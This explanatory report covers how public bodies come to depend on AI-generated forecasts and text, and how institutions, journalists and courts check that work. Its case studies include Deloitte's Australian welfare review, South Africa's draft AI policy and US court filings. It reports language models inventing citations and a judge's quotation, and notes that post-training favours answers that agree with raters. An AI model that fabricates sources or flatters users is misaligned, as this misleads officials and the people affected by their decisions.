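# How public institutions come to depend on AI-generated analysis, and who checks it

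## What AI-generated analysis is and how public institutions check claims

AI-generated analysis is any forecast, simulation, summary, report or argument that an AI system wholly or partly produced. Weather services now issue forecasts from models trained on past weather, and climate scientists test similar models over whole decades. Ministries, courts and their contractors use language models to summarise documents and to draft reports, briefings and rules. All of these institutions checked analysis before AI, but they usually assumed that a human author could explain each step.

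The output comes in two forms, numbers and text, which differ in how developers make them and in how they go wrong.

### Numbers from trained models

A conventional weather forecast comes from a physics-based model, a program that computes the future state of the atmosphere by solving equations of motion, heat and moisture. An AI weather model doesn't solve these equations. Its developers train it on decades of past weather, adjusting its parameters until it predicts each state of the atmosphere from the states just before. Nobody measured the past atmosphere at every point, so developers use a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. They mostly use ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

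ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, went into full operation on 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The model uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead. It then repeats the process with its own prediction as input. A ten-day forecast takes forty of these steps, which run in about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor. Nothing in this procedure enforces physical laws. The previous version often forecast negative rainfall, and sometimes more rain from convection than rain in total. The developers dealt with both faults by adding a final layer that confines the output to possible values, for instance by changing negative rainfall to zero. They left conservation of energy and mass for later work.

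Smoothing is a subtler fault. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* that a model trained to minimise its squared error tends towards the average of the possible futures. If a storm could hit either of two towns, a sharp forecast that picks the wrong one is penalised twice, for the missed storm and for the false one, so a forecast that blurs the storm across both towns scores better. One remedy is an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time whose spread shows the uncertainty.

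According to Beucler and colleagues, the best AI weather models still rely on physics-based models for training data, starting conditions and the benchmarks that measure their skill. For example, each member of ECMWF's AI ensemble starts from the initial conditions of the Centre's operational ensemble (*AIFS-CRPS*, 2024).

An AI climate model simulates years or decades, alone or joined to a physics-based core. It estimates how the statistics of weather change when conditions change, not the weather on a particular day. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, compared eight such models under common rules. Developers could train only on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2014, which left 2015 to 2024 for an out-of-sample test, on conditions not included in training.

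### Text from language models

A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and writes by predicting what comes next. Developers first fit it to a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it towards answers that people or tests rate highly (post-training). Neither stage gives the model a built-in step for looking up whether a sentence is true, though many products now add web search.

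Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive invented facts from this training. Producing a valid statement, they argue, is harder than judging whether a given statement is valid, because a model that produces statements implicitly judges every candidate. Take a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. The pretrained model's error rate when it writes then satisfies

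error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For arbitrary facts both subtracted terms are usually small. Spelling follows patterns, so a model misjudges few spellings. Birthdays follow none, and each true one has 364 false rivals. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach it to answer "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a blank or an error, so guessing raises the score.

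Like a birthday, a reference to the literature has a regular form, but its particular combination of author, title and year is arbitrary and often rare. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different plausible title, and all three were wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes fabricated citations, which refer to works that do not exist, from references to real works with the wrong authors, year or other details.

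*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites an early study in which 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. In a later study of mental health topics, the rate was 6% for major depression and 28 to 29% for less familiar disorders, which fits the account of rare facts. Web search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch examined ten systems with search or research functions and found that 3 to 13% of the web addresses the systems cited neither worked nor had any record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Those addresses probably never existed. The ten systems date from 2024 and 2025, so current rates may well be lower.

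Hallucination rates are unlikely to be zero. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two explanations besides the statistical one. The first is a proof that no language model can avoid invention on every possible input. The second is evidence that human raters, whose judgements steer post-training, prefer answers that agree with them. The paper also cites evidence that larger models have usable signals of their own uncertainty, so the rates could fall.

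### The checks that institutions already had

Weather forecasters have the most direct check, called forecast verification. They score each forecast against what instruments later measured, using fixed rules, and repeat this thousands of times. The method works the same way whether or not anyone can explain how the forecast was produced. Moldovan and colleagues used it to check the previous version of AIFS, an AI weather model, against European weather stations and found that it forecast light rain far too often.

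A department deciding on a tax or a hospital programme can seldom wait to see whether the analysis proves right, so it relies on procedure to check it. *The AQuA Book* (2025) sets out the United Kingdom's procedure. This guidance from the Government Analysis Function, which links analysts across departments, defines four roles. A commissioner requests the analysis, an analyst carries it out, an assurer checks it and an approver signs it off. In a small project one person may hold several roles, but the analyst may never also be the assurer. The checks include verification, which tests whether the work meets its specification, and validation, which tests whether it suits its purpose. The effort spent on checking should match the risk. Logs record each assumption, who made it and who accepted it.

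Internal auditors or the National Audit Office also audit the work, often afterwards. Sign-off sometimes misses errors. The Department for Education made an error in the school funding allocations for 2024–25 that its quality assurance did not detect. The department then commissioned an outside review and published the findings.

Scientific journals use peer review, in which experts who took no part in the work judge its methods and reasoning before publication but rarely repeat it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a United States agency must normally publish a proposed rule, consider comments, and state the final rule's basis and purpose. A court can set the rule aside as arbitrary if the agency's record does not support it. In a trial, the opposing side can cross-examine an expert witness about data, assumptions and rejected alternatives.

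Sign-off, agency records and cross-examination all need somebody who can answer for the reasoning, which is difficult when AI produced the analysis. The Government Analysis Function classes most AI models as black boxes, whose internal workings nobody can easily see or explain, so it puts more weight on the design and on experts who validate the output. Language models add a further risk because they will produce a fluent justification on request. That justification is more generated text and does not replace a record of how an analyst reached the conclusion.

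Independence also needs a stricter definition than the British rule, which separates people who can still share a source of error. A check is independent if its errors come from a different source than the errors in the work being checked. Two officials who put a question to the same language model provide roughly one check. AI weather and climate models have a similar problem because they are often both trained and judged on ERA5. Henn and colleagues acknowledge that observations poorly constrain some ERA5 variables and trends, including rainfall, and a model that copied such a flaw would score well for it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls review by a second language model insufficient and asks for tests against nature or formal proof.

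### Four ways to check a claim

How much any of these procedures can catch depends on what it takes to find out whether a claim is true. There are four cases:

- The outcome settles it within days. A forecast of 40 millimetres of rain on Thursday is right or wrong by Friday.
- Someone looks up the source. If a briefing cites an article from 2019, a clerk with library access can find out in minutes whether the article exists.
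- Someone redoes the work. If a report puts the cost of a new benefit at £300 million, an analyst has to rebuild the calculation from the data.
- Nothing settles it within the period of the decision. A city that must choose the height of a flood wall this year cannot wait to see whether a projection for 2080 was right.

Looking up a source is easy, but people still skip it. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that a scan by GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, found at least one invented reference in each of 50 submissions to a machine-learning conference. The peer reviewers had flagged none of them. Even when a link works, someone has to read the source to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

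Checking an analysis by redoing it takes a lot of work. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) argues that researchers have no other way to tell a supported answer from a misread or invented one. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a proof assistant, a program that checks a formal proof step by step, can do this work. The paper explains that this approach does not carry over easily to other fields, because a claim such as "the treatment had no significant effect" depends on units, probability distributions and sampling assumptions, and has no single correct formal translation. If checking an analysis takes as long as producing it, an office that adopted AI to save time will be tempted to check only a sample, or nothing.

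Long climate projections can be checked only indirectly. Beucler and colleagues point out that this is also true of physics-based models, which nobody can verify against unobserved climates. Henn and colleagues asked for simulations with the ocean surface 2 and 4 degrees warmer, and could compare the results only with what is plausible according to physics-based models. Agreement shows that an AI model resembles the reference model, but not that either resembles the future Earth.

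Most documents mix these cases. A report on flood defences may contain sixty references, a cost estimate and a projection for 2080, and checking every reference does not directly test the cost estimate. Fabricated citations matter partly because they can indicate poor checking elsewhere. When they are published, as in the report Deloitte delivered to the Australian government, it is fair to suspect that nobody tested the harder claims.

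### Use and dependence

An institution depends on an AI system when it can no longer produce or test the analysis without it. If it can still do either, it is only using the system. Dependence has little to do with how often the institution uses the system. A weather service that runs an AI model several times a day alongside a working physics-based model is only a user. A ministry that requests one cost estimate a year from a language model is dependent if it has nobody left who could produce or criticise such an estimate.

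Safety regulators make a similar distinction for contractors. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the operator of a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer". ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) describes this as the ability to understand where work is needed, specify it, supervise it, and review and accept the result. The operator need not be able to do all the work itself. ONR lists the Buncefield oil depot fire of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010 among the events to which decisions about contractors contributed directly. The Health and Safety Executive's *Intelligent customer capability* applies the principle to safety analyses that a firm buys in, and treats retaining "corporate memory" as key. A customer can't question a black-box model the way a site operator can ask a contractor's engineer why she chose an assumption,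 so the customer's own ability to test the work matters more when the analysis comes from such a model.

That ability can fade unnoticed. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through leaving the work to a machine. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) describes an institutional form of it, "capacity dissolution", in which an institution keeps producing reports or decisions while losing the capacity to explain, contest or repair them. The loss does not show in the output, which may even improve. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have prevailed. It differs from deskilling because the reviewer may still have the skill to find the error but fail to use it.

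*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off and still lack a workable alternative, which raises the question of whether delegation remains reversible in practice. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that skills do not return by themselves once the system is gone. An institution therefore has to find out beforehand whether its staff could work without the system. Social Europe's *AI's real danger is what it does well*, an opinion piece, proposes periodic tests of what staff can still do unaided. On the definition above, such a test should cover finding errors as well as producing work. Britain's energy department offers a precedent, as it uses a deliberately sabotaged model in its quality assurance training.

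### What each kind of evidence can show

Case reports and court records establish that a failure happened, and often show which check missed it and who eventually noticed. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because undetected errors leave no record. Evaluations of deployed tools do provide rates, but only for one tool on one task, and the figures become outdated as developers replace the models. Forecast verification is the strongest evidence available because it compares thousands of forecasts with measurements, but it covers only weather that has occurred. Model comparisons show where climate models agree about the past and where they differ in warmer conditions, but agreement among models trained on the same data is weak evidence that they are right.

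Publication data can reveal a change across a whole literature, such as a rise in papers or in invented references, but seldom its cause. Experiments can isolate a cause, for example by testing whether reviewers judge differently when they see the AI's answer first, but their participants usually have less at stake than an official does. Surveys measure how much people say they trust a system, which may differ from how they act at work. Theory can be used to work out when a check is worth doing and when two checks fail together, but somebody still has to confirm its assumptions in a real office. Tests of checking methods count how many errors people find with a given aid. Researchers often plant those errors, and planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes unprompted.

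## Case reports: government documents with invented sources

In 2025 and 2026, at least five public bodies published documents that cited works that don't exist, although looking up a cited work is one of the easiest checks to make. The Australian case is the best documented because two government departments released their correspondence with the consultancy Deloitte under freedom-of-information law. The letters and emails show which checks people made and what they missed.

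### Deloitte's review for the Australian government

The Targeted Compliance Framework is an automated system that penalises Australian jobseekers who do not meet their obligations, for instance by suspending their welfare payments. It issued nearly 350,000 suspensions in the first quarter of 2025, according to a Greens press release, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the system, hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review whether the software matched the law and official policy. Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a 237-page final report on 4 July.

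The Department of Finance (2025) released a letter of 2 September 2025 in which Deloitte described two uses of AI. DEWR had agreed in advance to the first, a ChatGPT-based tool that ran on DEWR's own cloud account and helped analyse the system's code. The second was during preparation of the documents for publication. Staff asked ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house tool, to shorten a summary of a court case and to turn the source list and draft citations into complete references that followed a style guide. MyAssist ran on GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-3.5 had fabricated more than half of its citations in an early test.

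What Deloitte called "publishing related tasks" included completing half-finished references, which means supplying titles, years and page numbers. Language models tend to invent arbitrary details like these. One of the false references shows how this may have happened. Terry Carney, a scholar of welfare law, published "Automation and conditionality" in the *Journal of Social Security Law* in 2024. Deloitte's report had the right author, journal, year and issue, but gave the title as "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State".

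Other references are harder to explain as formatting errors. In six footnotes of the final report, Deloitte cited six different page ranges of a book on administrative justice that it attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who never wrote it. If staff had entered a complete list of real sources, as Deloitte described, each footnote should correspond to a real work. Deloitte later named one source for all six, a three-author chapter with a quite different title, and gave no page numbers for it.

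Two checks took place before publication. Deloitte's staff reviewed the AI output, and the firm conceded that this review "corrected some errors" but did not find them all. Everyone on the team had received training on the importance of checking output against source materials. The client made the other check. In an email of 1 July, released by DEWR (2025), an assistant director listed twelve faults in the footnotes and page numbering. Nine concerned broken links, so somebody had evidently clicked through the footnotes. The invented books and articles had no links in the published version, so clicking would not have exposed them.

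The department probably published the report in early August. Brookes, in *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier*, described it that month as newly released, although other accounts give July. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, immediately recognised one of the cited books as an invention because he had never heard of it and thought it sounded preposterous (Fortune, 2025). He alerted the media (Newsday, 2025). On 22 August the *Australian Financial Review* sent the department four false references. Crawford had confirmed to the newspaper that neither of the two books listed under her name existed.

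Deloitte answered the same day. Its draft press statement said that the content of each cited article was accurate and that a few titles did not fully match their sources. In a letter that evening, Deloitte told the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and the reference list, and supplied replacement sources. It replaced an invented 2012 article on social security, attributed to Carolyn Adams, with a real 2014 article about the office of Australia's Information Commissioner. Deloitte put "Cf" before the new citation, which in legal footnotes marks a source that supports a point only by comparison. Somebody seems to have looked for this source after the sentence was written.

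Five days later the newspaper found an error outside the footnotes. Deloitte had quoted a "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case about an automated welfare debt. The judge's name was Davies, the order had no such paragraphs, and the quoted words were not in it. Deloitte's staff had asked a language model to shorten a summary of the same case. In three places the report also gave *Amato* the reference number of an unrelated migration case.

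After the first complaint, the department's own staff checked the footnotes and marked 46 of the final report's 140 entries "Review required". Some faults were trivial, such as a misspelt first name or an outdated edition, but in about twenty entries the checker could not find the source or noted that it did not exist. These included about ten works that the newspaper had not named, one of them a 2018 government overview of the framework under review. A failed search does not prove that a work is invented, and the checking was inconsistent. Staff marked one Ombudsman's report as misnumbered in three footnotes and as accurate in two others that gave the same number. They recorded only whether each source existed and was cited correctly, not whether it supported the sentence that cited it.

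The two sides then disagreed about what Deloitte had disclosed. Deloitte said to the finance department that it had told its client what had caused the errors. In correspondence that DEWR (2025) released, deputy secretary Tania Rishniw replied that nobody had told her department that AI was the cause. She noted that Deloitte had admitted not following its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and she asked for the final instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11.

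Deloitte refunded the same sum, according to the finance department's evidence to the Senate. A DEWR spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that the refund was over A$97,000, which is about 22% of the contract. iAfrica reports a refund of $290,000, but it most likely confused the refund with the contract price, since an Associated Press report carried by Newsday gives US$290,000 as the value of the whole A$440,000 contract.

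Deloitte sent corrected versions on 26 September, and the department published the final report on Friday 3 October, before a long weekend. Tadros and Karp (2025) counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*. The department mentioned "a small number of corrections" in its notice (DEWR). Deloitte also added a disclosure of AI use to the methodology sections, but its covering letter describes only the code analysis that the client had approved. The letter mentions no added disclosure for the work on citations and the court case, which had caused the known errors.

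In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), a letter of 14 October, chief executive Joanne Gorton accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Six weeks earlier, the firm had written that staff reviewed the AI output in line with its policies. These accounts point to different remedies. If the proper review did not happen, the firm needs to enforce it, but if it happened and missed a book cited six times, the review itself needs to change. According to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the web page for the report, the department replaced the corrected version on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", without giving details.

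### Other governments

South Africa published a Draft National AI Policy for public comment in April 2026. At least 6 of its 67 sources did not exist, according to a letter from the civil rights group Article One, and the news site News24 reported that several of the cited journals were also fictitious. *A government used AI to write its AI regulations* (Maruccia, 2026) reports that the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed on 26 April that he had withdrawn the draft. Malatsi thought the most plausible explanation was that drafters had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. He promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance, so the ministry apparently had a checking stage that failed to catch the invented sources.

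The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained sources invented by AI. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a public university in Germany, found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect, according to *Der Spiegel*. At that error rate, about 5%, a reader who checked ten footnotes at random would more likely than not find no errors.

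The "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health, which the Trump administration released in May 2025, cited studies that did not exist and attributed others to the wrong authors or journals. *The Washington Post* found that web addresses in its references contained a marker that ChatGPT typically leaves behind. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the errors "formatting issues", and the administration published a revised version within hours.

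In Canada, Deloitte wrote a 526-page report for Newfoundland and Labrador on how to deal with a shortage of nurses and doctors. The report cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). *The Independent*, a Canadian news outlet, exposed them in November 2025, a month after the Australian refund became public.

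| Document | What was wrong | Who found it | Time from publication to exposure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's welfare review, Australia | Invented books and articles, and an invented quotation from a judge | An academic, then a newspaper | Probably under a month | Two rounds of correction, refund of A$97,587, apology |
| Draft National AI Policy, South Africa | At least 6 of 67 sources did not exist | A civil rights group and a news site | Under a month | Withdrawal |
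| ENISA threat report, European Union | 26 of 492 footnotes incorrect | University researchers | Unclear | ENISA admitted the errors |
| MAHA report, United States | Nonexistent studies, wrong authors and journals | Journalists | Under a month | Revised version within hours |
| Deloitte's health report, Newfoundland and Labrador | Fake studies under real researchers' names | A news outlet | Unclear (exposed November 2025) | Corrected version, new disclosure rule for bidders |

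New cases continue to appear. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a US federal judge found the health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that a South Korean journal retracted a government-funded study of China's space industry because 17 of its roughly 40 references contained errors. The study cited a Chinese policy document on eye health. Consultancies also make such errors in their own publications, such as the KPMG report on AI that Hale (2026) describes in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*.

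In September 2026 the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk described an investigation by *Guardian Australia* into submissions that people and organisations send to parliamentary inquiries. The journalists wrote a program that extracted references from submissions to the current parliament and compared them with academic databases. They then read the submissions with many unmatched references and identified at least 39 that appeared to cite invented works. Although the submissions are not government documents, committees draw on them when they advise governments, so an invented study can enter official analysis without any official using AI.

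### Who finds the errors

Outsiders exposed the errors in all five cases in the table. Institutions may also catch invented sources themselves, but when an official finds one in a draft and deletes it, the catch goes unreported. Deloitte's reviewers corrected some AI errors before publication, and the public knows this only because the firm had to explain the errors that remained. A Korean case outside the table comes closer to self-correction. Researchers at a state science institute withdrew their own paper shortly after publication because AI had made up eleven of its references, although it is not clear who noticed first.

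The Australian audit suggests that the department could have checked the references in time but did not. After a newspaper pointed out four false references, department staff found about ten more doubtful works with ordinary searches, which they could have run in July. Their timetable allowed one day for comments on the draft, and the checker who emailed Deloitte treated the footnotes as a formatting matter.

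Rudge knew who had written what in a small field, knowledge that neither the firm's reviewers nor the department's link-checker seems to have used. The scholars whose names appear on invented works have the same advantage. But these experts can catch errors only in documents they can read, and many official analyses are never released. Rudge would not have seen the Deloitte report's errors if they had been in an internal briefing.

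Outside checks can also fail when the checker relies on an AI tool. One of the submissions that *Guardian Australia* examined, to an inquiry into domestic violence and suicide, attributed an invented work to a clinical psychologist at the University of Queensland. She found that a Google AI service treated the reference as a real paper and summarised its supposed contents. A clerk who looks up a suspicious title with such a tool may wrongly conclude that the source exists. A library catalogue or the journal's own index is safer because the AI tool is not an independent check.

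### The claim that the findings are unaffected

The responsible body usually replies that only the references are wrong. Deloitte's corrected *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025) states that the updates "in no way impact or affect" the findings, and DEWR accepted this. Malatsi took the opposite view of his own draft policy and withdrew all of it, although Maruccia expects most of the genuine provisions to return.

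Deloitte's reply may well be right about the report's main finding, that Deloitte could give no assurance that the welfare system operated lawfully. That finding came from comparing software with legislation, and from interviews and internal documents. It does not depend on a book about administrative justice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the system separately and concluded that agencies had cancelled income support unlawfully under one section of social security law, as Austaxpolicy summarises. The Ombudsman's investigation comes close to an independent check, at least for that conclusion.

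The reply is less convincing for the legal and policy arguments. Deloitte recommended that the department rebuild its software from flexible modules and cited Carney in support. The *Financial Review* objected that in his real article Carney argues against overly restrictive conditions on welfare, which made it an odd source for a point about software design. Deloitte answered that any conflict was "largely academic" and that modules would make it easier to bring human judgement into difficult cases. That may be a good argument, but it is Deloitte's own, and the footnote had attributed it to a scholar. Deloitte also cited the invented book in the shorter Statement of Assurance, as a source on the academic literature. The corrected version, *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), keeps the sentence but cites a different source in the footnote.

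If Deloitte could delete a dozen sources without changing any conclusion, the conclusions never depended on those sources. This supports the firm's claim but also counts against the report, because readers had taken the footnotes as evidence that the argument was based on research.

The timing also gives reason to doubt the assurance. Deloitte first gave it on 22 August, within hours of the complaint and before it had finished checking. Deloitte repeated it in nearly the same words after the newspaper had exposed the errors in the court case and the firm's later review had found further inaccurate output. Deloitte calls that review independent, but Deloitte's Chief Risk Officer directed it, and the released letters do not describe anyone repeating the analysis of the code.

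ACOSS, Australia's main welfare lobby, used the review's findings to demand an end to the system in *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*. DEWR had paused parts of the framework and plans to bring it back in stages through the rest of 2026 and into early 2027, according to People Matters (2026). Whether the code now matches the law matters far more to jobseekers than the footnotes do, and correcting the references does not show whether it does.

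### Disclosure rules and contract terms

After the Newfoundland case, Canadian officials changed the bidding terms for government consultants. According to iAfrica, bidders must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and the government may assess AI-related risks before or after it awards a contract. Nobody appears to have audited compliance yet.

The Australian case suggests that such a clause could miss some uses of AI. Deloitte disclosed that it intended to use AI for the code analysis, set out the risks and the tools, and obtained consent. The errors came from another use, which staff added at the end of the job and apparently regarded as clerical. A consultant filling in a tender six months earlier would probably not have listed it. Deloitte also admits that it did not follow its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Disclosure rules are more likely to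 work if they cover actual use at the time of delivery and explicitly include formatting, summarising and references.

A department's contract could instead require the contractor to submit a copy of each cited work, or of the relevant pages, with the report. This would probably have exposed the invented book attributed to Crawford before publication, whether or not anybody admitted to using AI. It would mean little extra work for a contractor whose staff have read their sources. The client would still have to check whether the pages support the claims, but could do so much more quickly.

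Australia relied mostly on its existing contract terms. The finance department considered whether the errors were a "Significant Event" under the consultancy panel agreement. Deloitte argued that the errors had no material adverse impact of the kind the agreement describes. By December 2025 the government was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers and asking other departments about the firm's work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The Greens proposed banning suppliers that behave unethically from government work for up to five years. The finance department told the Senate that it had learned of the errors from the media, so penalties under the contract also depended on outsiders finding the errors.

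There is little evidence about whether firms monitor themselves, and it is not encouraging. Fortune reports that in June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's accountancy regulator, warned that the four largest firms, including Deloitte, were failing to monitor how AI and automated tools affected the quality of their audits. Auditing is a different service from consulting, but a firm that does not measure AI's effect on its audits may not measure it in other work. Guidance and training alone also look weak, since Deloitte's whole team had completed the training. Chiara Gallese, a researcher in AI law, similarly argued that ENISA had no mandatory verification step and no clear rule for AI use.

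### What the cases leave out

These cases do not show how common invented sources are in government documents. Each fraction describes a single document that somebody already suspected, and the counts measure different things. South Africa's 6 of 67 are works that do not exist, ENISA's 26 of 492 are incorrect footnotes, and Australia's 46 of 140 include spelling mistakes. Estimating a rate would require checking every reference in a random sample of official documents. *Guardian Australia* came closer by searching a whole class of documents, but its count of 39 submissions is a minimum because the journalists read only those with many unmatched references. More than 100 submissions contained links with traces of ChatGPT, which is evidence that people used it but not that they made errors.

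AI's role is also less certain in some cases than in others. Deloitte traced its Australian errors to particular tools and tasks, Malatsi offered a plausible explanation, and the MAHA report contained telltale markers of AI use. But people garbled references before language models existed, and some faults in the Australian audit, such as a report attributed to the wrong parliamentary committee, could be human mistakes.

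Errors of reasoning are harder to find than invented sources. A catalogue search can expose an invented book. But if a language model misread a section of the welfare law and wrongly concluded that a line of code complied with it, the citation would be correct and every link would work. To find the mistake, somebody would have to read the section and the code and compare them again. Deloitte used its approved AI tool for this part of the job, and no newspaper has reported an error there. That could mean the analysis was sound, or that nobody outside the project had the code, the time and the expertise to test it.

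## Court records: AI errors in filings, evidence and rulings

A lawsuit gives someone a strong reason to check a government's analysis and lets a judge block a policy based on that analysis. Courts also receive AI-generated text from lawyers, litigants and police, and some judges' staff have produced it themselves.

### A court checks a health department

Since 2010 the US Congress has paid for local programmes to reduce teenage pregnancy. Three quarters of the grant money must go to copying programmes that rigorous evaluation has proven effective, and the rest to testing new ones. On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited grant applications under new terms. Applicants had to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS defined as "the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health", and avoid anything that "normalizes" teenage sex. Three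 days later HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants. Two counties and two non-profit groups sued on 14 July.

Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the new policy on 19 August in *Hennepin County v. HHS*. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), he wrote that the funding notices cited studies on body literacy that appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims made for them, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". According to a declaration filed by the plaintiffs, two of the seven cited articles appeared to be invented, and three more had not appeared in the journals named, although other journals had published articles with similar titles. HHS offered no evidence in reply. The judge inferred the use of AI from the pattern of errors, but nobody established that HHS staff had used it.

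The citations to studies that appear not to exist played a much smaller part in the decision than HealthDay (2026) suggested. Judge Cooper had to decide whether the policy was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act. Under that test, a judge may not replace the agency's judgement with his own. He asks whether the agency considered the factors Congress intended, dealt with the important aspects of the problem, and gave an explanation that fits the evidence it had. He may consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time. At the hearing, a government lawyer said that not all programming had to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper gave this no weight because the notices required both.

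He found the policy likely to fail for several reasons. Terms such as "normalize" were so vague that a grantee could not know how to comply. HHS required abstinence teaching everywhere without answering evidence that it does not reduce teenage pregnancy, and Congress had set aside a separate $35 million for such teaching. HHS also dropped earlier practices, including five-year grants and an expert review of the evidence for each programme, without acknowledging the change.

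The doubtful studies take up a few lines of a 61-page opinion. They count against HHS because the notices cited them to support body literacy, a subject for which HHS admitted a "near absence" of educational standards. If all seven articles had been genuine, the vague terms and unexplained changes would have remained, and Cooper would probably have reached the same result. The case therefore does not establish that invented citations are enough to make a policy unlawful. Cooper's conclusions are also provisional because he reached them before seeing the agency's full record.

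Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred HHS from applying the policy while the lawsuit continues, but did not restore the cancelled grants. Claims based on government contracts may belong in the Court of Federal Claims instead, and it was unclear whether these grants count as contracts. One plaintiff had already begun laying off staff. Another judge had earlier struck down HHS's 2025 guidance to grantees, but HHS put several of the same requirements into the 2026 notices. A plaintiff quoted in Public Citizen's *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* said communities were still without the programmes they had relied on.

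The lawsuit was a quick check on the references, though. The plaintiffs had a list of the faulty ones about three weeks after HHS published the notices. In Australia, the employment department had Deloitte's report for longer than that before a newspaper prompted it to check the references.

### Invented law in court filings

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in New York. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, describes it in his public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, and they cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the claimant's lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which were also generated by ChatGPT. In June 2023 the judge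 imposed a $5,000 penalty, more for the failure to correct the mistake than for the mistake itself.

Charlotin lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He doesn't count every fake citation or every use of AI. The list had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that analysed the download. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involve people who represented themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) classifies 3,609 individual errors. The filings cited a nonexistent case in 53% of them, misdescribed a real case in 26%, and misquoted one in 20%.

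An error reaches the database only if somebody detects it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision. If a lawyer spots a fake case in an opponent's draft and settles the dispute, the error is never entered. In July 2025, when the list had 206 cases, Charlotin told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were "many, many, many more". The role of AI is also often a guess. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

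It is unclear whether the problem is still growing. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's finding that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. But Legal Reader calls the American problem "accelerating", because the database shows 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025.

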